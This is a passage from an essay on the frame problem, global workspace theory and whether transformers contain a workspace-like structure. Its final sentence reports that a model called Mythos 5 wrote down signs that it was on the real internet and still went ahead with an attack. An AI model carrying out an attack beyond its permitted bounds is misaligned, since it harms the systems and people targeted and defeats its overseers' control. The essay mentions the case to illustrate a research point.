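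In their proposal, no central process has to determine what is relevant. Each specialist responds to the contents of the workspace when they bear on its own area, and the workspace combines the contributions one after another. When Dennett's robot considers pulling out the wagon, a process that deals with hazards could bring up the bomb, without any process having to prove anything about the colour of the walls.

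This removes the slow search through every implication, an advantage over the second and third robots. But each specialist still has to recognise what matters in its area, and the competition has to compare a hazard with, say, a low battery. If the strongest signal wins, we still need to explain why stronger signals would be more relevant. Fodor could ask the same question here as he did about human limits. Learning is again the most plausible answer, but it is still weak in unfamiliar situations.

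A transformer partly resembles this design because its heads work in parallel and add their results to hidden states that later layers can read. But a standard layer adds the output of every head instead of selecting one, and each token has its own hidden state. The closest thing to a serial workspace may be the text the model generates, since the model produces it one token at a time and can read all of it at later steps.

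A July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues concerns a workspace-like structure inside language models. If models have such a structure, they are closer to what Shanahan and Baars proposed, and researchers have a specific place to look for information that many parts of a model share. But the right information might still not get in, or the model might not act on it. Mythos 5, for example, wrote down signs that it was on the real internet and still went ahead with its attack.
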